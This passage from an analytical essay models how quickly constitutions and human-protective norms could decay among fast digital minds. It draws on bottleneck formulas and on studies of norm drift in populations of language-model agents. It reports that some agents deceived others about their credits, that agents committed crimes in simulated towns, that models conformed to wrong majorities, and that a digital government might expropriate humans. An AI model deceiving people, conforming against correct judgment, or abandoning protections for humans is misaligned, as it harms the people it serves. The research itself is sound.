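Another assumption is that subjective years are the right unit. Nineteen years is a little under two-thirds of a thirty-year political generation. If constitutions end mainly because new people take over, the half-life should stay at about two-thirds of a generation as generations get longer or shorter. With Hanson's century-long careers, the half-life would be about 63 subjective years, or 23 calendar days at k = 1,000. If a company replaced its minds twice a year, the half-life would be nearly four calendar months, however fast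 the minds ran.

Finally, the protection would have to end when the constitution does. If each new constitution instead had a 90% chance of keeping it, the protection's half-life would be ten times as long, at 190 subjective years, or about ten weeks at k = 1,000. For the protection to have an even chance of lasting fifty calendar years, its chance of being dropped at each replacement could be no more than about 1 in 2,600. These figures still leave out amendment, reinterpretation and neglect, any of which can end a protection while the constitution is still in force.

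Recovery might also be faster. Black Southerners waited 75 years to effectively regain the vote, which would take about four weeks at k = 1,000. Losing the vote for a month is a small loss if no election falls within it. But a digital government could seize human property in that time and put it to other uses, and seized property is not always returned. The Sioux, for example, have still not regained the Black Hills.

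## Does political change speed up when thinking does?

The seven-day half-life for constitutions holds only if politics has no slow steps, such as a harvest, a human election or a delivery of computer chips. Much of the disagreement over how long human-protective norms would last is about the number of these steps, because plausible estimates give half-lives from a week to nearly a decade.

### The bottleneck model

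The externally paced share, b, is the fraction of a process of change that runs on calendar time however fast the participants think. If the process takes one year at human speed, the slow part still takes b years when minds speed up, and the rest shrinks to (1 − b)/k years. That gives

effective speed-up = 1/(b + (1 − b)/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run on more processors. The table applies the law to the 19-year half-life of national constitutions.

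| Externally paced share (b) | Speed-up at k = 10 | Speed-up at k = 1,000 | Speed-up at k = 1,000,000 | Half-life at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | 9.5 years |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 10 | 10 | 23 months |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 | 11 weeks |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 500 | 999 | 2 weeks |
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 7 days |

If a share b of the process runs on calendar time, the speed-up can never exceed 1/b. When that share is a tenth, raising k from 1,000 to 1,000,000 gains almost nothing. One percent of 19 years is about ten weeks, so a ten-week campaign before a human vote, if nobody could skip it, would limit a thousandfold speed-up to about 91-fold.

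The formula covers steps that follow one another. But a constitution can also end in several different ways, and humans then fare much worse. Suppose half the yearly risk comes from crop failures, which don't speed up with thinking, and half from plots among officials, which do. At k = 1,000, the risk from plots rises a thousandfold, so the total risk rises about 500-fold and the half-life falls to two weeks. If all the risk came from plots that each spent half their time waiting for a harvest, the half-life would be nine and a half years. Even if plots made up only 1% of the risk at human speed, the half-life would fall to about 21 months. A slow step therefore protects a norm only if every way of ending the norm includes that step.

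### Which drivers of change run on which clock?

| Driver | Clock | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Argument and bargaining among digital minds | Subjective time | Speed of thought, and the hardware to pay for it |
| Turnover of digital minds | Either | Length of a career in subjective years, or the owner's release schedule |
| Turnover of humans | Calendar time | Birth, ageing and death |
| New technology | Mixed | Thought for mathematics and software; experiments and factories for most other things |
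| War and economic shocks | Mixed | Thought for plans, cyberattacks and market panics; transport and production for armies and food |
| Resource limits | Calendar time | Construction of mines, chip factories and power stations |
| Dealings with humans | Calendar time | Human speech, reading, voting and court hearings |

Argument among digital minds comes closest to running at full speed. However, *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), a paper on AI in research, points out that every simulation and round of debate between AI agents uses time, energy and computing power. A faction that wanted to spend a thousand subjective years arguing for the repeal of human pensions would have to pay for the hardware. That expense limits how many factions can do it, but it doesn't impose a minimum wait.

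Resource limits can cause conflict as well as delay it. If a new power station takes three years to build, minds at k = 1,000 have to share the existing supply for 3,000 subjective years, and a conflict over it seems likely in that time. That conflict might then run mostly at digital speed.

### Do people change their minds, or do new people replace them?

Population turnover is the driver of political change whose effect is hardest to predict here, because digital minds need not age. If societies change their values mainly by replacing people, fast minds that nobody replaces might keep their values for a very long time. But if values change mainly because individuals change their minds, faster thinking alone could weaken a norm.

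In 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, dropped the question. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) examines how such shifts happen, using three groups of adults who each answered the survey three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. If people change their views lastingly, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does. If they only waver around settled views, both earlier answers should predict the third equally well.

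One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If they had only been wavering, about half, or 129, would have kept the new answer in the third survey. 147 did, and the extra 18 people are less than 1% of the sample.

Kiley and Vaisey ran this test on 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour. About 40% of the measures showed no sign of lasting change. For most measures, less than 1% of people seemed to change lastingly within two years, and the figure never exceeded 5%. The results are consistent with people forming most of their views early in life and public opinion changing as the young replace the old.

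The exceptions included all six questions on gay rights, which showed lasting change in years when Democratic leaders and some Republican ones came out in favour of gay marriage. Support for legal marijuana was also rising, but mainly because of generational replacement. Changes of political party tended to last, perhaps because joining one is a public act. On a few questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, only adults aged 30 or under showed lasting change. A protection for humans might therefore lose support without any turnover if it became a prominent political issue and leaders turned against it.

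The test would miss a shift that moved everybody's answers by the same amount, and four years is a short time in which to look for change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, uses six longer-running panels and points to growing evidence that adults' values change after major life transitions. According to *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, studies disagree partly because researchers have asked whether people change and neglected how much. Still, a different statistical method applied to more than 500 of the survey's questions gives even stronger evidence that people's views are settled.

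Low rates of change add up at digital speed. Suppose that in every two subjective years 1% of minds lastingly change their view on some question, and that all minds are equally likely to do so. After a subjective century about 40% would have changed at least once, and after a thousand subjective years, which is one calendar year at k = 1,000, more than 99% would have. But no human data cover such a long period. The rate might fall as minds become more set in their ways, or the same few minds might account for most of the changes. Changes in opposite directions would also leave overall opinion where it was.

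Replacement could have a much bigger effect. By swapping a whole population of digital minds overnight, an owner could make a shift in values that took Americans three decades, and could make it in either direction. The owner could also undo a year of drift by restoring last year's versions. But values might not change at all if the new minds were emulations of the same adult with the same settled views. The pace of generational change would depend on who has the power to replace the minds and what they replace them with.

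### Would the bottlenecks give way?

The bottleneck formula holds b fixed, but people can sometimes remove a slow step. In a 2016 Econlib exchange about economic growth, Hanson and Caplan disagreed about how far this can go. Hanson had forecast that an em economy might double every month, week or day. Caplan called this the "single craziest claim" in Hanson's book and listed obstacles such as zoning, regulation and the need for natural resources and suitable locations.

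Hanson replied that someone could have used the same argument to rule out the jumps in growth from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. He asked whether people would really leave such obstacles in place if removing them might let a city or nation quickly dominate the world. Caplan answered that monthly doubling would mean overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", because bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. He thought one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance of monthly doubling, given that ems exist.

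By Hanson's estimates, the time the human economy took to double fell from about 250,000 years among foragers to 1,000 years among farmers and 15 years in the industrial era, which are speed-ups of about 250-fold and almost 70-fold. Two cases are weak evidence for predicting a third, but they show that Caplan's obstacles have been overcome before.

Hanson's forecast also contains bottlenecks. An economy that doubles every month grows 180 times as fast as one that doubles every 15 years, but his typical em thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human (k = 1,000), so the economy would not keep up with thought. In the formula, a 180-fold speed-up corresponds to a b of about 0.005, though this is only a rough match because he expects the growth to come mostly from making more ems. An em at that speed would see the economy double about once every 83 subjective years, so its world would seem to change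 more slowly than ours.

Caplan's expropriation and bottleneck objections to Hanson are hard to combine. The expropriation argument, which puts the risk to human property at about 40% a year, assumes that em politics runs at the full speed of em thought. If a tenth of the political process ran on calendar time, each calendar year would hold about ten years' worth of political change instead of 2,500, and the yearly risk would drop to about 0.2%. Caplan can reasonably raise both objections, since the expropriation argument borrows Hanson's assumptions. But anyone convinced by the bottleneck objection should find the 40% estimate less alarming.

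However, seizing wealth may meet fewer bottlenecks than creating it. Building a power station requires concrete, while transferring shares requires only a change in a database. Hanson's point about incentives applies especially to steps that exist only because a rule requires them. A ten-week wait for humans to vote lasts about 190 subjective years for a mind at k = 1,000, which gives it a strong motive to abolish the vote. Nobody can abolish the time concrete takes to set, so the slow steps most likely to disappear are the procedural ones, including those that give humans a say.

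### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a more moderate forecast than Hanson's. They think AI will more likely than not produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less. They estimate that the research effort AI can supply is growing about 25-fold a year, because each year the computing power for running models grows 2.5-fold and the models become ten times as efficient. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

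Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because ideas get harder to find and researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that making a century of progress in a decade would take about a 600-fold increase in total research effort over that decade. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort, which leaves a wide margin for delays from experiments and equipment. They add that slow fields need not hold back overall progress, because it is an average. For example, drug trials could stall while mathematics and computer science advanced quickly.

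The formula gives a tenfold speed-up for b = 0.1. If constitutions also ended ten times as fast, their half-life would be just under two years. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human decisions, and institutions with fixed schedules, to lag behind technology. They compare this to living through all the inventions of the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also imagine the Cuban missile crisis at ten times the pace, lasting 31 hours and leaving President Kennedy 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

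A president who also thought ten times faster would have had as much time to reflect as Kennedy did. The danger comes from events moving faster than the decision-maker can think. A legislature of digital minds would not have that problem in its own affairs, so the slowness that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect of human institutions is little evidence of how fast digital ones would change.

### What happens today when one stage speeds up?

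Software development already shows how slow human stages can limit a fast process. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and managing code. They compared developers who adopted AI coding tools with similarly active ones from a year earlier. With all the tools together, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180% more commits, which are saved batches of changes. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

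Human review and other later stages held back the rest. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes at each stage, so even unlimited automatic coding would raise final output by a limited amount. Users were also a constraint, since new apps became more common across four large app marketplaces but people's total use of them did not rise. Putting a 17-fold gain in code written and a 1.3-fold gain in releases into the bottleneck formula gives a b of about 0.75. Lines of code are a poor measure of thinking speed, so this is only a rough indication that human work still took up most of the time.

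Scientists report something similar. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists and found that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as physical experiments or data collection. Checking adds further delay, since 46% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of it verifying what the AI had produced. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), notes that the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

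A randomized trial gives firmer evidence of cause and effect. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), the company gave 400 social scientists access to its coding agent, Claude Code. After six months they had started 14% more projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Social science papers often take longer than six months, so an increase in papers may appear later.

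Better AI could remove many of these bottlenecks. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) includes scenarios for statistics and computer science in which research output roughly doubles with AI's present abilities. If AI took over every non-physical stage, output would rise by at most 15 or 16 times. A ceiling of 16 corresponds to a b of about 0.06, though these fields depend on laboratories less than most.

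These results apply to digital politics only where some steps still depend on humans or physical work. Hall contrasts a mathematical proof, which researchers can check against formal rules, with a predicted protein function, which they have to test in a living system. Repealing a law is more like checking the proof. The repeal takes effect once enough votes are recorded, so if the voters, clerks and judges are all digital, b could be close to zero.

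### Which norms are most exposed?

Norms that purely digital processes can change are the most exposed. Their number depends on which institutions humans have handed over to digital minds. The table covers the case where they run the legislature, the courts and the main registries, and humans have no veto.

| Protection | Fastest way to lose it | Slow step on that route |
|---|---|---|
| Bank deposits and shares | An order to change the ledger | None |
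| A state pension | A vote to cut payments | None, though humans may not notice until the next payment |
| The right to vote | A ruling that reduces the weight of human votes | None, though the loss has no effect until the next election |
| Living in one's own house | A transfer of title, followed by eviction | Physical removal |
| Protection from being killed | Repeal, or an end to enforcement | The physical means to kill, which may already exist |

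Financial assets are the least safe, which is a problem for Hanson's hope that humans will live as retirees on their investments. A house is a little safer because somebody has to remove the occupant, but the owner may lose the legal right to it long before anyone comes to do that.

A human veto would add a slow step to repeal, provided that digital minds couldn't override it the way Congress overrode the consent rule in the Kiowa and Comanche treaty. Digital courts could also reinterpret a protection without repealing it. Neglect might be even quicker. If the digital officials who investigate fraud against human savers stop opening cases, the law against it loses its force the same day, even though its text hasn't changed.

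## How do norms form and drift among language-model agents?

Whether officials keep opening fraud cases depends on custom as much as law. There is no digital society in which to watch such a custom form or fade. The closest thing available is a group of language-model agents, programs that choose what to say or do by querying an AI trained on huge amounts of text. Since 2024, researchers have had groups of these agents play simple games and recorded which habits the groups settle into and what leads them to abandon those habits.

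A norm can change through drift or selection without anyone deciding to change it. Drift is change that accumulates by chance, as when a surname dies out in a village because the last families with that name happen to have only daughters. Selection occurs when some variants spread better than others. Drift weakens as a population grows but selection doesn't, which matters because digital populations could be very large.

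### The naming game

In the naming game, two players each pick a name for the same thing without conferring, and they succeed if the names match. Then they switch partners. Nobody sees the whole group. No name is better than another, so any agreement that spreads is a pure convention, like driving on the left.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 agents, all running on the same language model. The names were ten letters of the alphabet. A match earned both players 100 points and a mismatch lost them 50. Each agent's prompt, the text that instructs it, listed its last five interactions but did not mention a wider group. With three of the four models they tried, the whole group was using one letter within about 15 rounds. They ran this version 20 to 40 times per model.

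Some letters won far more often than others, though each should have won about equally often if all were equally good. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues cut the choice to Q and M. With no history, an agent using Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 tries, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. By its third interaction, it chose M about 56% of the time. The bias came from how the model responded to its own history. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. A developer could therefore test digital officials one at a time, find no bias against humans, and still see that bias appear in the group.

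Once a group had agreed on a letter, it kept using that letter indefinitely. Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. The share of these committed agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. Groups using Llama 3.1 abandoned their less favoured letter even without committed agents. In comparable experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25%.

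For most of the models, a minority counted as large enough only if it overturned the convention within 30 rounds, so a smaller one might succeed given more time. At one round a day, 30 rounds would take a month. Minds at k = 1,000 that held one round per subjective day would finish in 43 minutes. But these agents remembered at most five interactions, so five meetings with the minority erased their memory of the old convention. Minds with long memories would probably be harder to convert.

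### How chance alone produces agreement

It is odd that a group with no preferences agrees on anything. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, explains it with a model of what he calls memetic drift:

1. Each agent's belief is a set of probabilities, one for each possible label. With three labels and no preference, these are 33%, 33% and 33%.
2. A randomly chosen speaker says one label, drawn according to its probabilities. Suppose it says B.
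3. A randomly chosen listener moves part of the way towards that label. If it moves a tenth of the way, its probabilities become 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for C.
4. When the listener later speaks, it says B 40% of the time, which nudges others towards B.

The first speaker said B by chance, but the listener treated it as evidence and passed it on. Agreement begins this way because reducing a belief to one word leaves out the probabilities behind it. If speakers could share their full probabilities, every listener would hear 33% for each of the three options, and nothing would change.

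Tanaka derives an approximate time for the group to reach agreement:

rounds to agreement ≈ (mN/α²) × ln[(1 − 1/K)/(1 − U)]

- N is the number of agents. A round is N messages, so each agent listens once per round on average.
- α is the fraction of the way a listener moves towards each message.
- m is the number of labels a speaker draws for each message.
- K is the number of possible labels.
- U is the level of agreement that counts as consensus. It is the sum of the squares of the labels' average shares, which is 1/K for an even split and 1 for unanimity.
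- ln is the natural logarithm.

In an example with 100 agents (N = 100), each agent moves its beliefs a tenth of the way towards each message (α = 0.1), hears one label at a time (m = 1) and chooses among three labels (K = 3). The agents count as agreed when U = 0.9, which means that one label has about 95% of the average belief. The first part of the formula is 100/0.01, or 10,000, and the logarithm is about 1.9, so agreement takes about 19,000 rounds. That is 52 years at one round a day, or about five hours at one round a second.

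The formula counts rounds of messages, not elapsed time, so a group that has exchanged 19,000 rounds has drifted equally far whether they took decades or an afternoon. Minds run at k = 1,000 would drift a thousand times faster if they still held one round per subjective day and never had to wait for humans, so the 52 years would become 19 days.

Drift is slower in a large group because each message changes only one listener, so it moves the group's average belief by at most α/N. These random steps partly cancel out, and their combined effect grows with the sum of their squares. N steps of size α/N give a sum of α²/N per round, so ten times as many agents need ten times as many rounds to drift as far. Drawing more labels per message also slows drift, because the message is then closer to what the speaker believes.

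Tanaka tested the predictions on groups of GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which received no points or rewards. The number of messages needed for agreement rose roughly with the square of the group's size, as the formula implies. Tanaka calculated this number only from runs that ended in agreement.

### Why weak biases decide the outcome in large groups

Suppose there are two labels and speakers lean very slightly towards one of them. Let s be the strength of the bias, which multiplies a speaker's odds of saying the favoured label by exp(s). At s = 0.001, a speaker with no other preference says it 50.025% of the time. In Tanaka's model, starting from an even split,

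chance that the favoured label wins ≈ 1/(1 + exp(−mNs/α))

The table uses this bias with α = 0.1 and m = 1. The middle columns show how long drift alone and the bias alone would each take to produce agreement (U = 0.9).

| Agents (N) | Rounds for drift | Rounds for the bias | Chance that the favoured label wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,600 | 29,000 | 52% |
| 100 | 16,000 | 29,000 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 161,000 | 29,000 | over 99.9% |
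| 10,000 | 1.6 million | 29,000 | practically 100% |

A shared bias takes the same number of rounds to determine the norm in a group of any size, because it pushes every agent in the same direction and the pushes add up instead of cancelling. Random drift is slower in larger groups, so ten agents settle on a norm by chance long before the bias has much effect, while in a group of a thousand the bias determines the norm before drift can.

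In experiments, too, outcomes become more predictable as groups grow. When Tanaka had GPT-4o agents choose between "Dog" and "Cat", either word could win in a group of 8, but "Cat" won consistently in a group of 800. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) also finds that the outcome becomes predictable above a critical size. Anagnou and Salge (2026) point out in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that this size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words. The largest groups were simulated from the models' measured response probabilities because running so many language models would have cost too much.

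In Ashery and colleagues' experiments, groups of up to 200 agents agreed in about as many rounds as groups of 24. But these agents earned points for matching and nearly always switched letters after a failure, which pushes a group toward agreement much more strongly than drift does.

Random drift is therefore a minor worry for human-protective norms in a large society. By the first formula, a million agents with the same settings as the earlier hundred would need about 500 years to drift into agreement, even at k = 1,000. A slight but persistent bias is more dangerous. Suppose a custom of protecting human savers has 99% of the average belief in a population of 100,000 or more, and speakers lean towards dropping it by the tiny amount in the table. The custom's share would fall to 1% after about 92,000 rounds, which would take 250 years at one round a day and three months at k = 1,000.

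The calculation assumes some initial dissent, because in Tanaka's model an agent that is certain of a label never says another one. It also assumes that agents copy each view in proportion to how often they hear it. If they are disproportionately drawn to the majority view, an established norm can resist a bias against it. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured both the pull of the majority and the bias in groups of 20 to 500 agents using three models. As the groups grew, the pull of the majority held steady or strengthened slightly, while the bias tended to weaken. This would help preserve protections that most digital minds already support, but it would make lost ones harder to restore.

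### Ten generations of a donor game

Agents in the naming game are never replaced. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) added turnover in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Twelve agents using the same model each started with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, half of them could give some away, and the recipients got double what the donors gave. No two agents met twice, so giving could benefit a donor only through its reputation. Donors saw what the recipient had given in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

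After each game, the richer half of the agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined the next game. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for ten generations, five times with each of three models.

Groups using Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous in three of their five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that there may be a threshold of initial generosity below which cooperation doesn't develop, but five runs are too few to establish one. Cooperation declined in all five GPT-4o runs, and in several Gemini 1.5 Flash runs it rose and then collapsed.

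In another version, donors could punish recipients by paying to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's wealth. The option to punish made Claude agents somewhat richer but Gemini agents poorer. Claude agents used it in 0.06% of encounters, and Gemini agents used it in 14%.

Much of the change may have come from the newcomers. In the best run for each model, new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes call this evidence anecdotal. If newcomers do drive the change, a norm can erode without any dispute, because each generation shifts it slightly in the same direction. A custom that weakened by 1.65% per generation, about the rate at which donations fell in the best GPT-4o run, would lose half its strength in 42 generations, or about 15 months at k = 1,000 (33 generations a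 year).

The experiment's rules also imposed selection by removing the poorer half every time. A digital society that kept its most profitable minds and deleted the rest would work similarly, but one that replaced minds without regard to wealth might not.

### Five societies that voted on their own rules

The longest of these experiments is also the one that most resembles politics. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) simulated a town with more than 40 locations, live news and weather, and over 120 actions available to agents, such as sending a message or stealing credits. Unlike agents in the naming game, these had lasting memories. They could also run out of energy and die. They all started under a constitution that banned theft, violence, arson and deception. Any agent at the town hall could propose a change to it, which needed 70% of the vote to pass.

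Akkil and colleagues ran five such towns for 15 days, each with ten agents. Only the underlying models differed.

| Population | Alive at the end | New constitutional articles | Voting | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 32 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 12 | Moderate, with regular dissent | Extreme, and rising throughout |
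| Grok 4.1 Fast | None; all dead within four days | 0 | A few proposals | Extreme |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 0 | No votes | Low |
| Mixture of all four | 3 of 10 | 15 | The most active, with close votes | Rose quickly, then levelled off |

The same written rules produced a peaceful town, a violent one and two dead ones, so the constitution didn't settle how the agents treated one another. Even in the peaceful town, Claude agents begged for credits while falsely claiming to have none left. Akkil and colleagues found 18 such cases, more than in any other town, by checking agents' statements against the town's accounts. Passing a measure didn't guarantee a result either. The mixed town approved a new member called Lux and adopted a protocol for welcoming it, but Lux never appeared.

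The Claude town added 32 articles in 15 days, while the US constitution has gained 27 amendments since 1789. But ten agents with no outside interests to reconcile can make laws much more easily than a nation can.

Some agents behaved differently when they shared a town with other models. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in only 0.4% in the mixed town. Gemini agents went from 5.3% to 4.2%. Claude agents committed no offences on their own and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift and conclude that an agent's good behaviour depends partly on its neighbours. If so, a digital mind that respected human property in testing might stop doing so among minds that didn't.

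The evidence for this is thin. The published numbers come from one run per town. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each town several times with similar overall results, but the figures varied. One agent committed all three Claude offences, and the Grok figure for the mixed town comes from only three agents. The differences between models are much larger and therefore more believable. In the mixed town, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 offences.

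### Are these really norms?

Suppose every official in a digital society prosecutes fraud against humans. They may all believe they ought to, or each may find it beneficial. They would act the same way in both cases until prosecution stopped benefiting them. *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) argues that earlier studies can't tell such cases apart because they record only what agents do. A norm also requires expectations about what others typically do and what one ought to do.

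In one experiment, each agent received 10 tokens and decided how many to put into a pot. The pot grew by 60% and was shared equally among a group of four, so an agent got back only 0.4 tokens for each one it contributed. Twelve agents played 20 rounds in each run. The experiment used four small models, with ten runs for each combination of model and rules. After each round, the agents privately reported what they thought was typical and what they thought was right.

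Agents came to agree on both, but more closely on what was typical. Just asking the question raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens, probably because the answers went into the agents' later prompts. The method therefore helped create the norms it was measuring.

Muralidharan and colleagues also replaced four of the twelve agents with newcomers whose prompts told them that half the usual contribution was proper. When the newcomers arrived after 20 rounds, the gap between them and the others almost closed within five more rounds. When they arrived after 10, some of the gap remained. This fits the idea that norms strengthen with age, although a comparison of only two ages is weak evidence. The newcomers could change their minds, unlike the single stubborn agent in the naming game, which could convert 47 others. The danger from turnover may therefore depend on whether new digital minds arrive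 open to local norms or already committed to something else.

Anagnou and Salge raise a different problem. They count a shared behaviour as a norm if agents maintain it by affecting something that matters to one another, and if similar groups can settle on different versions. The naming game meets this definition, but only because the researchers told the agents to maximize their points. The donor game's prompt similarly includes the instruction "Your goal is to maximize the number of units you have". Such experiments show that language models can sustain a norm once someone gives them a goal, but they don't show what would matter to the models without one.

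*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this. Its agents draw on a shared resource that regrows, such as a fishery, without being told how their choices turn into gains. Each round, they propose rules in plain language and vote on them. Models differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation. But the researchers still set the stakes, because an agent that ran out of wealth starved.

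This gap matters for human-protective norms because Hanson's ems would have careers, savings and rivals, and human wealth would be worth taking. An agent choosing between Q and M gains nothing from either letter. These games can indicate how quickly a convention spreads through a population, but not whether it would last among minds that would gain from breaking it.

Models may bring some concerns from their training. Anagnou and Salge cite experiments in which language models gave up correct answers to match a unanimous group, although nobody had told them to value agreement. They suggest that models learn this tendency to conform from human writing. Respect for property or human life might carry over in the same way, but none of these games tests for it.

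### Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a discussion site like Reddit where AI agents post and humans mostly watch. Researchers did not give the agents points for conforming. According to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), the site had over two million registered agents within weeks, far more than any experiment.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 of the agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of the communities they posted in and enforced those norms on agents from elsewhere. But Li and Lu (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, analysed 122,438 posts from about the first five days and found little sustained exchange. A few agents attracted most of the attention, and agents seldom replied to those who had replied to them. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social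 Graph* (2026) raises the question of whether the posting is social or "largely an as-if performance". If agents rarely answer one another, similar posts may reflect similar training more than any shared norm.

Researchers also disagree about how friendly Moltbook is. *Form Without Function* (2026) summarizes two studies of its content. Manik and Wang found that toxic replies were rare in 39,026 posts and took this as a sign that the agents were regulating themselves. Riegler and Gautam found widespread hostility to humans in 19,802 posts, along with coordinated networks of bots, and rated the site a critical risk. Human operators can also change the agents' instructions at any time, so people may be causing shifts in what the agents post. Moltbook is weaker evidence about norms among independent digital minds than its size suggests.

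### What passes to the next model

In all these games, the agents' memories changed while the models' weights, the numbers set in training, stayed fixed. A new group using the same model therefore starts afresh, however strongly an earlier group came to favour a letter or a rule. Norms can build up over generations of models only if something carries them into training.

One way norms can pass between models is through published text, since new models learn partly from what older ones wrote. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) analyses this loop using a much simpler kind of program, which predicts each word from the few before it. If a word makes up a fraction p of the text and the program writes M new words, the chance that the word is missing from them is (1 − p)ᴹ. A word that occurs once in 100,000 has a 30% chance of being missing from 120,000 new words. If the next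 program learns only from those new words, the word is lost permanently.

A norm that everyone accepts but hardly anyone mentions could disappear this way without anyone opposing it. But a large body of text protects against accidental loss here too. With ten million new words, the chance of losing that word is practically zero, and real models train on far more. Selection is again the stronger force. Riis shows that text loses its deeper structure when publication only reproduces what is already common, whereas filters that select for quality or correctness can preserve that structure indefinitely. A filter could equally preserve or remove arguments for protecting humans. Norms are also passed on this way only when someone trains a new model, however fast the existing ones think.

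## Would competition push digital minds to run as fast as they can?

The seven-day half-life for constitutions, like most of the other short figures, assumes that digital minds run at k = 1,000. Running them that fast costs money, and if slow minds were good enough for most purposes, digital politics might move at close to the human pace. But if every increase in speed brought more money or power, k could end up far above 1,000.

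### One fast mind or many slow ones

Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be proportional to its speed over a range from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. A subjective year would then cost the same at any speed in that range.

Suppose a budget pays for 1,000 years of thinking per calendar year, and a job needs a total of 1,000 years of thinking. How long the job takes depends on how much of the work is sequential, meaning that each step builds on the last.

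| Minds the budget buys | Fully divisible job | 1% sequential | Fully sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at k = 1,000 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 10 at k = 100 | 1 year | 1.1 years | 10 years |
| 100 at k = 10 | 1 year | 2 years | 100 years |
| 1,000 at k = 1 | 1 year | 11 years | 1,000 years |

Searching a huge archive for forged documents is divisible, while a long proof in which every result depends on the previous one is sequential. Even if only 1% of a task is sequential, the slow team is badly delayed, because one member needs ten years to do that part while the other 999 wait.

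The single fast mind always does at least as well as the slow team, and it needs only one set of memory where the team needs a thousand. There are still reasons to run slower minds, even though these numbers seem to give none. One mind would probably have to retire long before it finished the job. Large jobs also require different skills, and a mind that switches between surgery, accounting and law will probably be worse at each than a specialist. Minds also have to talk to one another and act on a physical world that doesn't speed up with them.

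### Why a thousand times human speed?

Hanson's typical speed of k = 1,000 is a compromise between two pressures, one of which is obsolescence. If the em economy doubles every month, an em with a century-long career at k = 100 works for one calendar year, during which the economy doubles twelve times and the em's job changes beyond recognition. At k = 1,000, the same career lasts about five weeks, and the economy a little more than doubles.

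The other pressure is signal delay. A conversation feels natural if the delay is shorter than the speakers' reaction time, which for humans is roughly a tenth of a second. At k = 1,000, that is a ten-thousandth of a second of clock time. Light travels 30 km in that time, so two minds can be at most 15 km apart for a signal to go there and back. At k = 1,000,000 the limit is 15 metres, so a parliament would have to fit inside one building. An answer from 10,000 km away would take at least 18 subjective hours to arrive.

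Neither pressure firmly determines the figure of 1,000. A fast mind could slow down for the occasional distant call, so delay is a better explanation for why colleagues would cluster together than for why they would stop at 1,000. The obsolescence argument depends on Hanson's forecast that the economy would double every month, which Caplan thinks is almost impossible. If the economy kept doubling every 15 years, a speed of about k = 6 would keep an em's skills just as current.

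Heat is a limit too. Hanson expects cooling pipes to fill about half the volume of em cities, and ems to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting their hardware. Packing minds closer together shortens the delays but makes the heat harder to remove.

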